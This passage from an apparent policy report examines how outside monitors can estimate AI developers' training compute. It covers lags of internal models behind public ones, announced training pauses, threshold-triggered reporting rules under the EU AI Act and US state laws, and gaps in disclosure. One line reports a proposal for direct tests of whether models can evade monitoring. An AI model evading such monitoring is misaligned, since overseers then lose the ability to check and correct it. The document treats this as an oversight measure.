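Nearly equal losses may also mean that the two models share a base. In that case, Anthropic would have finished pretraining by August and spent the next three months on reinforcement learning, testing and preparing the release. The August model may have been much less capable than Fable 5.2, just as GPT-4o was less capable than o3, so a lag estimated from losses may not match the lag in capability.

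Index scores can provide a separate estimate. After a study inside Anthropic, METR published a chart of the company's scores that included unreleased models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, noticed that two of the internal models had the same dates as public ones and scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. That is about three weeks of progress at the chart's recent trend of 29 points a year, or six weeks at Epoch AI's industry trend of 14 points a year. The estimate is much smaller than three months partly because it measures something different. dprkay takes each pair to be two versions of one pretrained model, so the gap shows how much better the internal version was, not how long the public had to wait for an equally good model.

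A monitor can use the lag to estimate the loss of a lab's best internal model from that of its best public one. With a lag of three months and METR's faster slope for OpenAI, the internal loss would be about 0.04 lower than the public one. A public model at 0.76 would imply an internal one near 0.72, most of the way to the range in which Pachocki expects new abilities. The three-month lag is Anthropic's, so this estimate is only a guess until OpenAI discloses dates for its own internal models.

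Leaving out internal models can also hide a change in the trend. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the pace changed only in a single jump with Claude Mythos. Including the internal models makes that argument hard to maintain and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9.

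### Announced pauses and delays

Developers sometimes report a date instead of a result. OpenAI announced a pause in training in 2026. Anthropic stated in its prospectus and later in an essay that it had moved the start of a pretraining run from November 2026 to January 2027. Outsiders cannot see either event, so a monitor has to work out what traces those events would leave.

A short pause would be hard to detect in a loss record. If releases scatter around the trend by 0.02, one release has to be about 0.033 above the trend to stand out with 95% confidence. At OpenAI's recent pace of 0.156 a year, a pause would have to last two and a half months to produce that gap. At the pace before 2026, it would have had to last a year and a half.

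Release dates are little better as evidence of when a run started. If Anthropic's run takes three to four months and the public release follows two to four months later, a November start would lead to a release between April and July 2027, and a January start to one between June and September. A release in June or July would fit either start date. The outsider would also have to know which model came from that run.

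The company's data centres would stay busy too. Chips that are not pretraining a new model can run experiments, train existing models by reinforcement learning or serve customers, and their power use would look much the same from outside. The word "pretraining" is also ambiguous. If a developer continues to train an old base model, as Vladimir Nesov thinks both companies do, that model's loss can keep falling while the start of the new run really is on hold.

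Even a genuine delay may slow the developer's progress only slightly. Two months of algorithmic improvement at 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year raises efficiency by 10% to 32%. If the developer's hardware is also growing fourfold a year, as Epoch AI expected of Anthropic in 2026, it grows by 26% in those two months. A run that starts in January could therefore have about 40% to 70% more effective compute than one of the same length that started in November. Lorica reports that Anthropic raised a version of this problem in its reply to OpenAI, saying that developers under a limit on pretraining could spend the time finding better ways to train and would have a reason to push reinforcement learning harder despite its own risks.

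A date in a prospectus deserves more weight than one in an essay, because investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus. That gives the company a strong reason to get the date right, and it has much less reason to in an essay. But Mowshowitz also quotes a disclaimer in the prospectus that Anthropic's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". The two passages are compatible, since a company can postpone one run for any reason without promising anything about the rest. A monitor should record the postponement as a change in one date, not as evidence of a policy of slowing down.

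Mowshowitz, who wants the labs to slow down, sees securities law as one obstacle to disclosure. Before Anthropic published its loss curve, he thought it might have to wait until December 14, when the quiet period after its share listing ended, because publishing any figure missing from the prospectus could invite a lawsuit. Anthropic published the curve on December 4. He had also complained that the company preferred capability tests to loss but had not named a concrete measure.

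According to IT之家, Kaplan's reply named capability indexes, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, and auditors inside the company. Kaplan also proposes that developers keep a new model out of internal use for a time before it helps build its successor. Outsiders could use published losses to monitor Pachocki's plan for common limits, if they trusted the figures. Only the auditors could confirm a delay in internal use, because outsiders couldn't see it.

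A monitor can check a delay only if the original date was on record before it passed. If a developer reveals the old and new dates together, outsiders cannot tell whether it ever meant to start earlier. A monitor therefore needs to ask for the next planned date in writing and in advance, along with a definition of what counts as the start.

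## Requests for updates triggered by thresholds

An outside monitor can get newer figures from a developer either at fixed intervals, such as every quarter or year, or when a specified event triggers a report, such as a model's training compute passing a threshold.

Reports due on fixed dates are easy to enforce, because anyone can see when one is missing. But if a threshold crossing is equally likely at any time, the monitor learns of it half a reporting interval late on average. Compute at the frontier grows 1.5-fold in a quarter and fivefold in a year. If developers must instead report within two weeks of crossing a threshold, compute grows only about 6% before the report is due. Under this rule, however, no report is due most of the time, so an outsider can't easily distinguish a developer with nothing to report from one that has failed to report.

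### Send-on-delta

Engineers who design sensor networks face a similar choice, because each message uses some of the network's capacity. Miskowicz (2006), in *Send-On-Delta Concept*, described a scheme in which a sensor sends a new reading only when its value has moved by a set amount, δ (delta), since the last one it sent:

|x(t) − x(last report)| ≥ δ

If x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute and δ is 0.30, a developer reports whenever the compute of its leading model has doubled or halved. The example developer from the section on extrapolation has a drift μ of 0.40 a year and yearly noise σ of 0.25. For a random walk, the average time between reports is (δ/μ) × tanh(μδ/σ²), which comes to 0.72 years, or about nine months.

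As *A Unified Framework for Innovation-based Stochastic and Deterministic Event Triggers* (2025) explains, the sensor and the receiver can also share a forecast, and the sensor then reports only when the true value departs from that forecast by δ. If the forecast has the right drift, only noise causes reports, and the average interval between them becomes δ²/σ², or 17 months. The developer sends half as many reports, and the monitor's estimate stays within the same margin. A poor forecast mostly adds reports and has little effect on accuracy. If both sides had assumed the industry's drift of 0.70, the developer would report about every eleven months.

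### Silence as information

Under either scheme, the monitor learns something when no report arrives. *Improved event-based particle filtering in resource-constrained remote state estimation* (2022) defines H as the set of all values that would not trigger a report. If the receiver knows the trigger rule, it can infer from the absence of a report that the true value is in H.

The monitor can therefore treat silence as a kind of censored report. If the example developer has promised to report any doubling from its last figure, 5 × 10^25 FLOP, then six months of silence would lower the monitor's estimate by the same amount as an announcement that the developer's leading model is still below 10^26 FLOP.

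This works only if every report that is due arrives. *Predictive and Self Triggering for Event-based State Estimation* (2016) makes the same point about sensors, where silence is informative if the channel loses no messages. A developer can miss a report through oversight, a dispute about what counts, or a decision to hide the crossing. If it fails to report a crossing with probability q, and the monitor's forecast put the chance of a crossing at P, then

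P(crossed, given silence) = qP / (qP + 1 − P)

In the example, P is 29% after six months. With q at 10%, silence lowers it to 4%. After two years, P is 92%, and silence lowers it only to 53%. So silence from a fairly reliable developer starts as good evidence but becomes poor evidence over time. A monitor can reduce this problem by also requiring the developer to sign a statement at fixed intervals that it has nothing to report.

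The date of a triggered report also carries information. *The value of timing information in event-triggered control* (2016) shows that a sensor can sometimes keep a system stable by sending a single bit at each event, because the bit's arrival time also gives the receiver information. Some of that information is lost if the report is delayed. If a developer says "we have passed 10^26" on the day it happens, the monitor knows the compute almost exactly. If the statement could be up to a year late, a developer whose compute is growing at the frontier's rate could be anywhere from 10^26 to 5 × 10^26.

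### When the monitor should ask

Under send-on-delta, a sensor reports when its reading has changed by a set amount since its last report, which it can do because it measures the value itself. A developer can likewise evaluate a trigger precisely because it knows its own compute, but the monitor has to trust it to do so. If the monitor evaluates the trigger instead, it doesn't depend on the developer to initiate an update, but it has only a forecast of the developer's compute.

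The monitor can decide when to ask by comparing two costs. Let R be the cost of a request and M the cost of missing a crossing. If the chance of a crossing is P, not asking has an expected cost of P × M, while asking costs R. The monitor should therefore ask when

P > R / M

R includes staff time on both sides and any goodwill the monitor loses by asking. M is the harm from not knowing until the next opportunity to ask, so it is smaller for a monitor who can ask again next month. The rule assumes that the developer answers truthfully. If only a fraction h of requests get a useful answer, the cut-off rises to R/(h × M).

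Suppose that missing a crossing is five times as bad as making a request, so the cut-off is 20%. With the drift known to be 0.40, the chance that the example developer's leading model is above 10^26 reaches 20% after 4.8 months. The central estimate is then 7.2 × 10^25, and it doesn't reach 10^26 until the ninth month. Waiting until then would mean asking when the chance is 50%, which makes sense only if missing a crossing is at most twice as bad as making a request. An independent researcher who gets useful answers to half their letters would have a cut-off of 40% and should write after about seven and a half months.

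The table gives the number of months from the last report to the request, for the three versions of the forecast in the section on extrapolation.

| Cut-off | Drift known to be 0.40 | Drift estimated from the two reports | Drift blended with the industry's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 9.0 | 9.0 | 6.1 |

At cut-offs of 20% or less, the choice of growth rate changes the date of the request by less than six weeks. The costs that determine the cut-off matter more, so a monitor should put more effort into choosing the cut-off than estimating the growth rate. The monitor can calculate the request date and schedule the request on the day the latest report arrives. Engineers call a similar arrangement self-triggering.

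If a legal duty begins when the first model crosses the threshold, the monitor should use the chance that at least one model has crossed it so far, which is higher. In the example, this would bring the request forward by up to three weeks.

### False alarms and repeated requests

With a cut-off of 20%, four out of five first requests will be made when no crossing has happened. That is acceptable if missing one crossing is as bad as making five requests, as the cut-off assumes. But each additional request may do more harm than the last, because a developer that has answered "no" four times may take the fifth request less seriously.

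The developer's answer determines how soon the monitor should ask again. If the developer says that its leading model still used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the monitor can wait almost another five months. If it reports 7.2 × 10^25, the central estimate, the chance of a crossing returns to 20% in about seven weeks. If the next answer also matches the forecast, the following request is due after only three weeks. If the developer answers "no" without giving a figure, the monitor can wait a little under two months.

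The requests become more frequent as the developer approaches the threshold. Above about 9.1 × 10^25, the error in the report is enough to keep the chance over 20%, so a monitor following the rule would ask continually. This is partly an artefact of the random walk, which assumes that compute changes every day. The leading model's compute actually changes only when a new model replaces it or the developer trains the old one further. After a "no", the monitor could therefore set a minimum interval before asking again, or wait for signs of a new model. Better still, since the developer knows its own plans, the monitor could ask it to send notice as soon as it expects to cross the threshold, instead of asking repeatedly.

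### Outside evidence and growing uncertainty

Outside evidence can justify a request before the planned date. If an event is K times as likely when the developer has crossed the threshold as when it hasn't, observing that event multiplies the odds of a crossing by K. Three months after the last report, the example developer has a 7% chance of being above 10^26. Evidence with a K of about 3.4 would raise that to 20% and justify asking immediately. A large new data-centre lease might be strong enough, while a jump in benchmark scores would be weaker evidence.

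Cloud companies could supply stronger evidence. Ansari describes a proposal for them to count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, so a warning at half that threshold would come at about 35 million. But a cloud company can see only its own part of a run that a developer splits between providers, and it can't see a run on the developer's own chips.

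If the estimate for a developer has become too vague, a monitor may also want an update even when the developer is far from any threshold. The monitor can set a limit on the uncertainty s(t) and request an update when s(t) exceeds it. A limit of 0.29 corresponds to Epoch AI's "Confident" label. The forecast for the example developer reaches this limit nine months after the developer's last report if the monitor had to estimate the drift, or 16 months if the drift is known. Uncertainty in this model depends only on the time elapsed, so the trigger amounts to a regular reporting schedule for each developer, with shorter intervals for those whose growth is erratic.

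*Distributed Event-based State Estimation* (2015) reviews a more selective trigger, which Marck and Sijs proposed in 2010. It uses the difference between the receiver's estimates before and after a new measurement to gauge how informative that measurement is. In AI training, only the developer could evaluate this trigger, because it requires the new figure.

### The European Union's notice

Of the rules described here that are now law, only the one in the EU's AI Act makes a developer report a compute figure when it crosses a threshold. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model passes 10^25 FLOP, or after it becomes known that the model will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are not binding, but they set out how it will apply the Act. Under them, a developer is expected to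 estimate a model's total compute before starting the main pretraining run. If the estimate is over the threshold, the two weeks start then. If it is under, the developer must track compute throughout the model's life in case the total rises.

The notice often covers a planned training run, so the Commission may learn of a large run before it begins. The developer must state the compute to two significant figures and explain how it estimated the figure.

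The permitted error of 30% matters more than the deadline. An honest developer that reports nothing could have used as much as 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and frontier training compute takes about two months to grow by a factor of 1.3, which is four times as long as the deadline.

The guidelines also specify which compute counts. As a general rule, developers should include everything that contributes to the model's capabilities:

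| Counts towards 10^25 FLOP | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and other training of the model itself | Evaluations and safety tests |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Synthetic data that anyone can obtain |
| Training any earlier models whose weights the developer merges into the new one | Training a larger model from which the new one learns by distillation |
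| | Failed experiments and exploratory research |
| | Reward models and other auxiliary models |

Leaving out the larger model's training compute greatly lowers the total counted for a distilled model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP and uses it to teach a smaller one, and that generating the teaching data and training the smaller model take 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The smaller model is under the threshold, although much of its ability comes from the larger run.

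The Commission also treats a pretraining run and all later development of it by the same developer as a single model. A developer that keeps training an old base model might therefore send only one notice across several releases. A model that never leaves the company may require no notice, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

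If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the developer. It can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP based on its capabilities or impact. Fines for general-purpose models can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The Commission's power to ask

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce requests for information under Article 91 of the Act. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, a deadline, and the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The threat of a fine makes a useful answer more likely, so under the cost rule above, the Commission can justify asking at a lower probability than an independent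 researcher could.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, while Mondaq gives August 29. Some concerned the security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mondaq does not list training compute among the subjects. The AI Office has therefore used its power to request information, but there is no public sign so far that it has done so to update a compute estimate.

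### The American state laws

California, New York and Illinois all set their threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the number mirrors the reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order. In all three states, the threshold determines which developers and models the law covers but does not trigger compute reporting.

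California's SB 53 counts compute from pretraining and from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its threshold. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that most of the law's requirements apply only if the developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Large developers must periodically send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risks from using models internally. These summaries are about risk, but the office could learn from them that a powerful unreleased model exists. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, the summaries are confidential.

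The engrossed text of Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded final passage, requires large developers to send such summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate in writing. A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model above the threshold. The report must include the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and, for large developers, summaries of risk assessments. It does not have to include training compute.

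The engrossed text also combines an annual deadline with a trigger. From January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement and renew it every year, or earlier if the information in it changes materially. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the state must publish a list of the developers that have filed. The duty applies only to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations and that pass the revenue test. A developer's presence on the list is therefore indirect public evidence that it has at least begun such a run. It isn't proof, because a cautious company could file early, and it doesn't show the run's date or size.

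New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will also produce a public list. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* lists a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file or to correct false information, which is tiny for a company with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. An amendment signed in March 2026 replaced the act's original compute-based definition of large developers with a revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The 10^26 threshold for models remains. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the amended law gives the Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, so the department may be able to ask for more detail without a new law.

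### The federal rule that never took effect

In September 2024, the U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that developers report every quarter on training runs above 10^26 operations, including runs they planned for the next six months. The rule was meant to implement the 2023 executive order, which also covered large computing clusters. The bureau had not finalized the rule when the new administration revoked the order in January 2025.

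The proposal would have combined a threshold, which would have spared small developers, with a calendar, which would have made missing reports easy to notice. A later executive order from the Trump administration set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models but left the director of the National Security Agency to set the compute threshold, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

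The table compares these rules with a proposal from Anthropic.

| Rule | Compute threshold | Company size test | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | Notice within two weeks of crossing or foreseeing it |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue, for most duties | Periodic summaries on internal use |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Revenue, for large-developer duties | Disclosure statement from 2027 |
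| Illinois SB 315 (engrossed text) | 10^26 | Revenue, for most duties | Summaries every three months or on another schedule; statement yearly or after a material change |
| US rule proposed in 2024 | 10^26 | None | Every quarter |
| Anthropic's proposal | 10^25 | Revenue or research spending | Risk report at least every six months |

### What a fixed threshold misses

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated in two ways. It covers more ordinary models as developers build larger ones, and it may miss dangerous models as better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. With algorithms improving 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take between 4 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP in two years, and the lower figure is below even the European threshold.

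The second problem already affects the American laws. According to Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were below 10^26 FLOP. Under the Illinois text, releasing such a model would not require a transparency report, however capable the model was. If Anthropic had trained even one larger model, it would still have company-wide duties, but these apply to the models above the threshold.

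According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed SB 53 in response to opposition by dropping models below the compute threshold and raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers. Instead, a state agency makes yearly recommendations to the legislature, which is slow compared with algorithmic progress.

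In Europe, most of the pressure has been to raise the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on local companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts supported a revision and a way for developers to argue that a model does not belong in the category. The Commission's guidelines already allow such arguments. Researchers cited by Ansari recommended 10^26 with periodic reviews. The Commission can change the number without new legislation, and *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for the year. But by April the Commission had not committed to an update, even though tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months (Bertuzzi, 2026,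 *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

### Anthropic's call for 10^25

Anthropic (2026) has argued for the lower figure since June 2026, when it published a proposed framework mainly for the US federal government. The framework would cover developers whose models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, if they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic bases the numbers on its current understanding of how much training a potentially dangerous model requires. It thinks that amount may fall, in which case a threshold based on capabilities might make more sense. It also wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year. In December, McCandlish added the company's own models as an example.

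The European objections also apply to this proposal, though less strongly. A low threshold covers many models that are far from the frontier, but Anthropic's size test would exempt most small companies. Because of that exemption, a small developer could train a dangerous model efficiently and remain outside the law. At the estimated rates of algorithmic progress, better methods would cancel out a tenfold cut in the threshold in 1.4 to 3.9 years, so the yearly review matters at least as much as the starting number.

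Another trigger in the framework does not depend on the exact compute figure. A developer would have to publish a system card whenever it released a covered model materially more capable, in any of four risk categories, than those it had released before. This is send-on-delta applied to capability, and it would catch an efficient model that a fixed threshold of 10^26 misses. But whether a model is materially more capable is much harder to check than a compute figure, and the developer would make the first judgement.

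The proposal does not ask developers to publish their compute, and it would forbid independent evaluators from disclosing confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. A lower threshold would put more models under scrutiny without necessarily helping outside monitors estimate their training compute.

Much of the dispute arises because the same compute threshold determines both who must report and who must carry out expensive safety work. Regulators could set a separate, lower threshold for reporting, since developers already have to track their compute to know whether the law applies, and sending the figure to a regulator adds little work. The EU does something similar on a small scale. Its guidelines treat 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, and developers of such models must generally keep documentation that the AI Office can request, while the heavier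 duties begin at 10^25 FLOP. A regulator could also require a new figure each time a developer's largest training run doubled. At the rate frontier training runs are growing, a developer would report about every five months.

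## Incomplete reports

A developer can answer every request honestly and on time without giving a monitor enough information to work out its training compute. Developers may omit information deliberately, but many gaps have ordinary causes. For example, a developer that rents its chips may not know how much energy they used because only the cloud company has the readings.

### Kinds of gap

The simplest gap occurs when a lab reports nothing. Wan and colleagues looked for nine pieces of information about the compute behind each company's flagship model. OpenAI had adequately disclosed none of them for o3, and Anthropic none for Claude 4.

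Some developers give a bound or a range instead of a figure. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported that training its model had emitted the equivalent of 2 to 300 tons of carbon dioxide, a 150-fold range. Its energy range was far narrower, at 570,000 to 760,000 kWh, so most of the uncertainty about emissions must have come from the source of the electricity. A monitor estimating compute should use the energy range and ignore the emissions range.

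A developer may also give usable figures for only some of its models. The Chinese company MiniMax published enough about most of its models for Epoch AI to estimate their compute, but not enough about Hailuo 02, a video model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) could only estimate that training Hailuo 02 cost between $5 million and $51 million. They estimate that final training runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's spending on research compute. Leaving out the Hailuo models would cut that to 12.2%.

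Other figures cover only some stages of the work. DeepSeek's total of 2.788 million chip-hours for V3 includes pretraining and later training stages but, as DeepSeek pointed out, excludes earlier research and experiments.

A figure with no stated method is hard to use even if it is accurate. Epoch AI cites reported figures for OpenAI's 2024 research compute of $3 billion for "compute to train models" and $1 billion for "research compute amortization", but finds the meaning of the split unclear. Epoch AI's own breakdown for that year has about $5 billion of research compute, including about $500 million for final training runs. Those runs make up 10% of the $5 billion, but would make up 17% of the $3 billion.

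### Stages that a total may leave out

In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts at a task and then learns from them. Generating takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and learning takes about six. If the developer trains once on everything the model generates, a count of the learning alone covers 75% of the stage's computation. If the developer keeps only one attempt in four, the model generates four tokens for each one it learns from. The stage then takes 14 operations per parameter for each token kept, and the same count covers only 43%.

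Chip-hours are also a poor guide to how much compute reinforcement learning uses, because chips work less efficiently while generating text. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% utilisation for pretraining. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. At the geometric midpoints of these ranges, a chip-hour of reinforcement learning adds 44% as many operations as a chip-hour of pretraining using the main-text figures, and 14% using the appendix figures.

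Synthetic data is training material that a model wrote. Generating it with a model the same size as the one being trained takes a third as much compute as training on it once, and more if the developer discards much of it.

Failed and experimental runs often account for much more compute. Developers test ideas at small scale, rehearse parts of the final run, and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI and 12.3% at Z.ai, another Chinese company. Z.ai's spending figure leaves out the hardware it owns, so its true share is probably lower.

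These are shares of spending, and they probably understate the final runs' share of the operations, because experiments use chips less efficiently. If final runs took 10% of the spending at 30% utilisation and everything else ran at 15%, the final runs would account for 18% of the operations.

A report on a distilled model can omit the training of the larger model it learned from, which may have taken far more compute.

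IBM and Writer, which both sell AI to businesses, were the only companies that told Wan and colleagues what their flagship models cost to build. IBM said its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model cost $10 million in total, with $4 million going to data processing, $2 million to trial runs to choose training settings, $2 million to the final pretraining run, and $2 million to later training and related experiments. IBM could therefore honestly have reported Granite's cost as either $2 million or $10 million. Writer spent $7–8 million, about $6 million of it on compute and $1.5 million on research and development.

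A monitor can't safely use one developer's ratio of final run to total to fill a gap in another's report. The final run was about 20% of IBM's total and 80% of Writer's. Dividing the $6 million for Writer's final run by IBM's 20% would give a total of $30 million, four times the true figure.

### One model, six totals

The example developer from the section on extrapolation reported 5 × 10^25 FLOP for its leading model, counting every stage of training. Suppose the model has 100 billion active parameters and that pretraining used 50 trillion tokens. In reinforcement learning, the model generated 40 trillion tokens and learned from 20 trillion of them. An earlier model of the same size generated 25 trillion tokens of synthetic data, including material the developer threw away. Failed and experimental runs took another 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The model also learned from a larger, unreleased model that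 took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train.

| Work counted | FLOP added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3.0 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| Learning in reinforcement learning | 1.2 × 10^25 | 4.2 × 10^25 |
| Generating attempts in reinforcement learning | 0.8 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Generating synthetic data | 0.5 × 10^25 | 5.5 × 10^25 |
| Failed and experimental runs | 5.0 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^26 |
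| Training the larger model | 2.0 × 10^26 | 3.05 × 10^26 |

A lab could truthfully report any of the six totals as the compute the model took. The largest is ten times the smallest, which is about 17 months of growth at the frontier's rate. The European rule leaves out experiments and the larger model, so the total under it would be 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

A change of definition can also look like growth. If the developer reported pretraining alone one year and every stage of training the next, its compute would seem to have risen 1.7-fold even if it had trained two identical models.

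The best definition depends on what the monitor wants to know. Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the frontier can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip much of the experimenting. The final run therefore better measures what it would take to copy a model, while the total with experiments better measures what it took to invent one. If followers do save in this way, final runs should take a larger share of their research spending. MiniMax's figures fit that prediction and Z.ai's do not, so the evidence is inconclusive.

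### How much developers disclose

The third edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Wan and colleagues published in December 2025, was still current in October 2026, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). Its nine compute indicators cover compute for the final run, compute including research, run length, hardware, hardware provider, energy, carbon emissions, water, and how compute was divided among teams.

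| Company | Compute indicators satisfied |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer | 100% |
| DeepSeek | 44% |
| AI21 Labs, Meta | 22% |
| Alibaba, Amazon, Google, xAI | 11% |
| Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI | 0% |

The average score is 26%, but without IBM and Writer it would be 12%. Those two were also the only companies to disclose the compute of the final run. The compute provider was the only item that most companies disclosed, and it is of little help in estimating how much compute was used. A company with a high score may still not have disclosed a number, because it can earn credit by explaining that it lacks a figure and naming the firm that has it.

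The index's overall average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell in 2025. The researchers changed their methods both times. In 2024 they began asking companies to submit their own reports, which brought out much new information. In 2025 they kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged. Only seven of the 13 companies submitted a report that year, so the researchers collected the evidence for the other six themselves.

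Comparing each company's scores across years avoids the effect of the changing list of companies, but not the effect of the new indicators. Between 2024 and 2025, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon lost between two and six. The stricter indicators could explain the small losses but are less likely to explain the large ones, since the same indicators applied to all six companies.

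The EU's AI Act is a test of whether a duty to publish fills such gaps. Since August 2025, it has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) notes that this duty applies even to free open-source models, which are exempt from much of the other paperwork. The summaries cover training data, not compute, but they are among the few documents that the Act requires developers to make public.

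In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz looked for public summaries of training content using search engines, AI search tools, model pages, company websites and technical reports (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found four, from Hugging Face, the Swiss Apertus project, the Polish project SpeakLeash and Bria AI. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

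Apertus's document scored 92.9% on transparency, while a similar document that Microsoft published for its Phi-4 model scored 33.3%. In response to the official template's question about public training data, Microsoft wrote that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

A missing summary does not prove a breach. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market when the duty began. The Act also sets no single place for publication, so the search may have missed some summaries. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), by the same researchers, suggests that large companies were taking advantage of the year between the start of the duty and the start of enforcement. When that year ended, the AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies about missing summaries, so the gap was still wide. The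 work of preparing a summary can't be the main obstacle, because small open projects have done it.

### Data missing at random, and data missing because of their value

The effect of a gap on a monitor's estimates depends on why the figures are missing. Let x be the logarithm of a model's compute and g something that a monitor can observe about every developer, such as its type of business. The data are missing at random if, among developers with the same g, the chance of disclosure does not depend on x:

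P(disclosed | x, g) = P(disclosed | g)

A monitor can correct for the gaps if the disclosed models are typical of their groups. Suppose that companies serving businesses have 20 models, with an average x of 24, where training compute is 10^x FLOP, and disclose ten of them. Companies serving consumers have 20 models, with an average x of 26, and disclose only two. A plain average of the 12 disclosed figures is 24.3, or about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The monitor can instead average each group separately and weight the two averages equally, because the groups are the same size. This gives the correct average of 25, which corresponds to 4.6 times as much compute.

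Weighting fails if developers are less likely to disclose a large run than a small one from the same kind of company. Wan and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which the developers of the models that took the most compute, by Epoch AI's estimates, disclose the least. The cause may be competition among the leading companies rather than size itself, but a monitor who ignored the pattern would get the same bias either way. Weighting also fails if a whole group discloses nothing, because giving IBM's figures more weight provides no information about OpenAI's.

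Small models are also underreported. Epoch AI warns that models far below the frontier are less likely to have public documentation or to meet the criteria for its list of notable models. As a result, counts of small models are too low, and averages over the listed models may be too high.

### A trend fitted to what developers disclose

Suppose the largest training run in the industry grows fivefold a year from 10^24 FLOP. Each year, developers also train one model a third as large and one a tenth as large. They disclose every run for three years. After that, they either withhold the largest run each year or withhold every run above 10^26 FLOP. The table shows the largest disclosed run in each case.

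| Year | True largest run | Biggest run withheld from year 4 | All runs above 10^26 withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 5.0 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 4 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 4.2 × 10^25 | 4.2 × 10^25 |
| 5 | 6.3 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 6.3 × 10^25 |
| Yearly growth from a fitted line | 5.0-fold | 3.6-fold | 2.8-fold |
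| The line's forecast for year 6 | 3.1 × 10^27 | 7.5 × 10^26 | 2.9 × 10^26 |

The forecast for year 6 is too low by a factor of 4 if developers withhold the biggest run and by a factor of 11 if they withhold everything above 10^26. The monitor would conclude that growth had slowed, although only disclosure had changed.

Over a longer period, the two cases diverge. If developers always withhold the biggest run, the disclosed figures soon grow fivefold a year again but stay at a third of the true values. A monitor who fitted a line to only the later years would get the right growth rate. If developers withhold everything above a fixed level, the disclosed figures cannot rise past that level, and the apparent growth rate falls towards zero.

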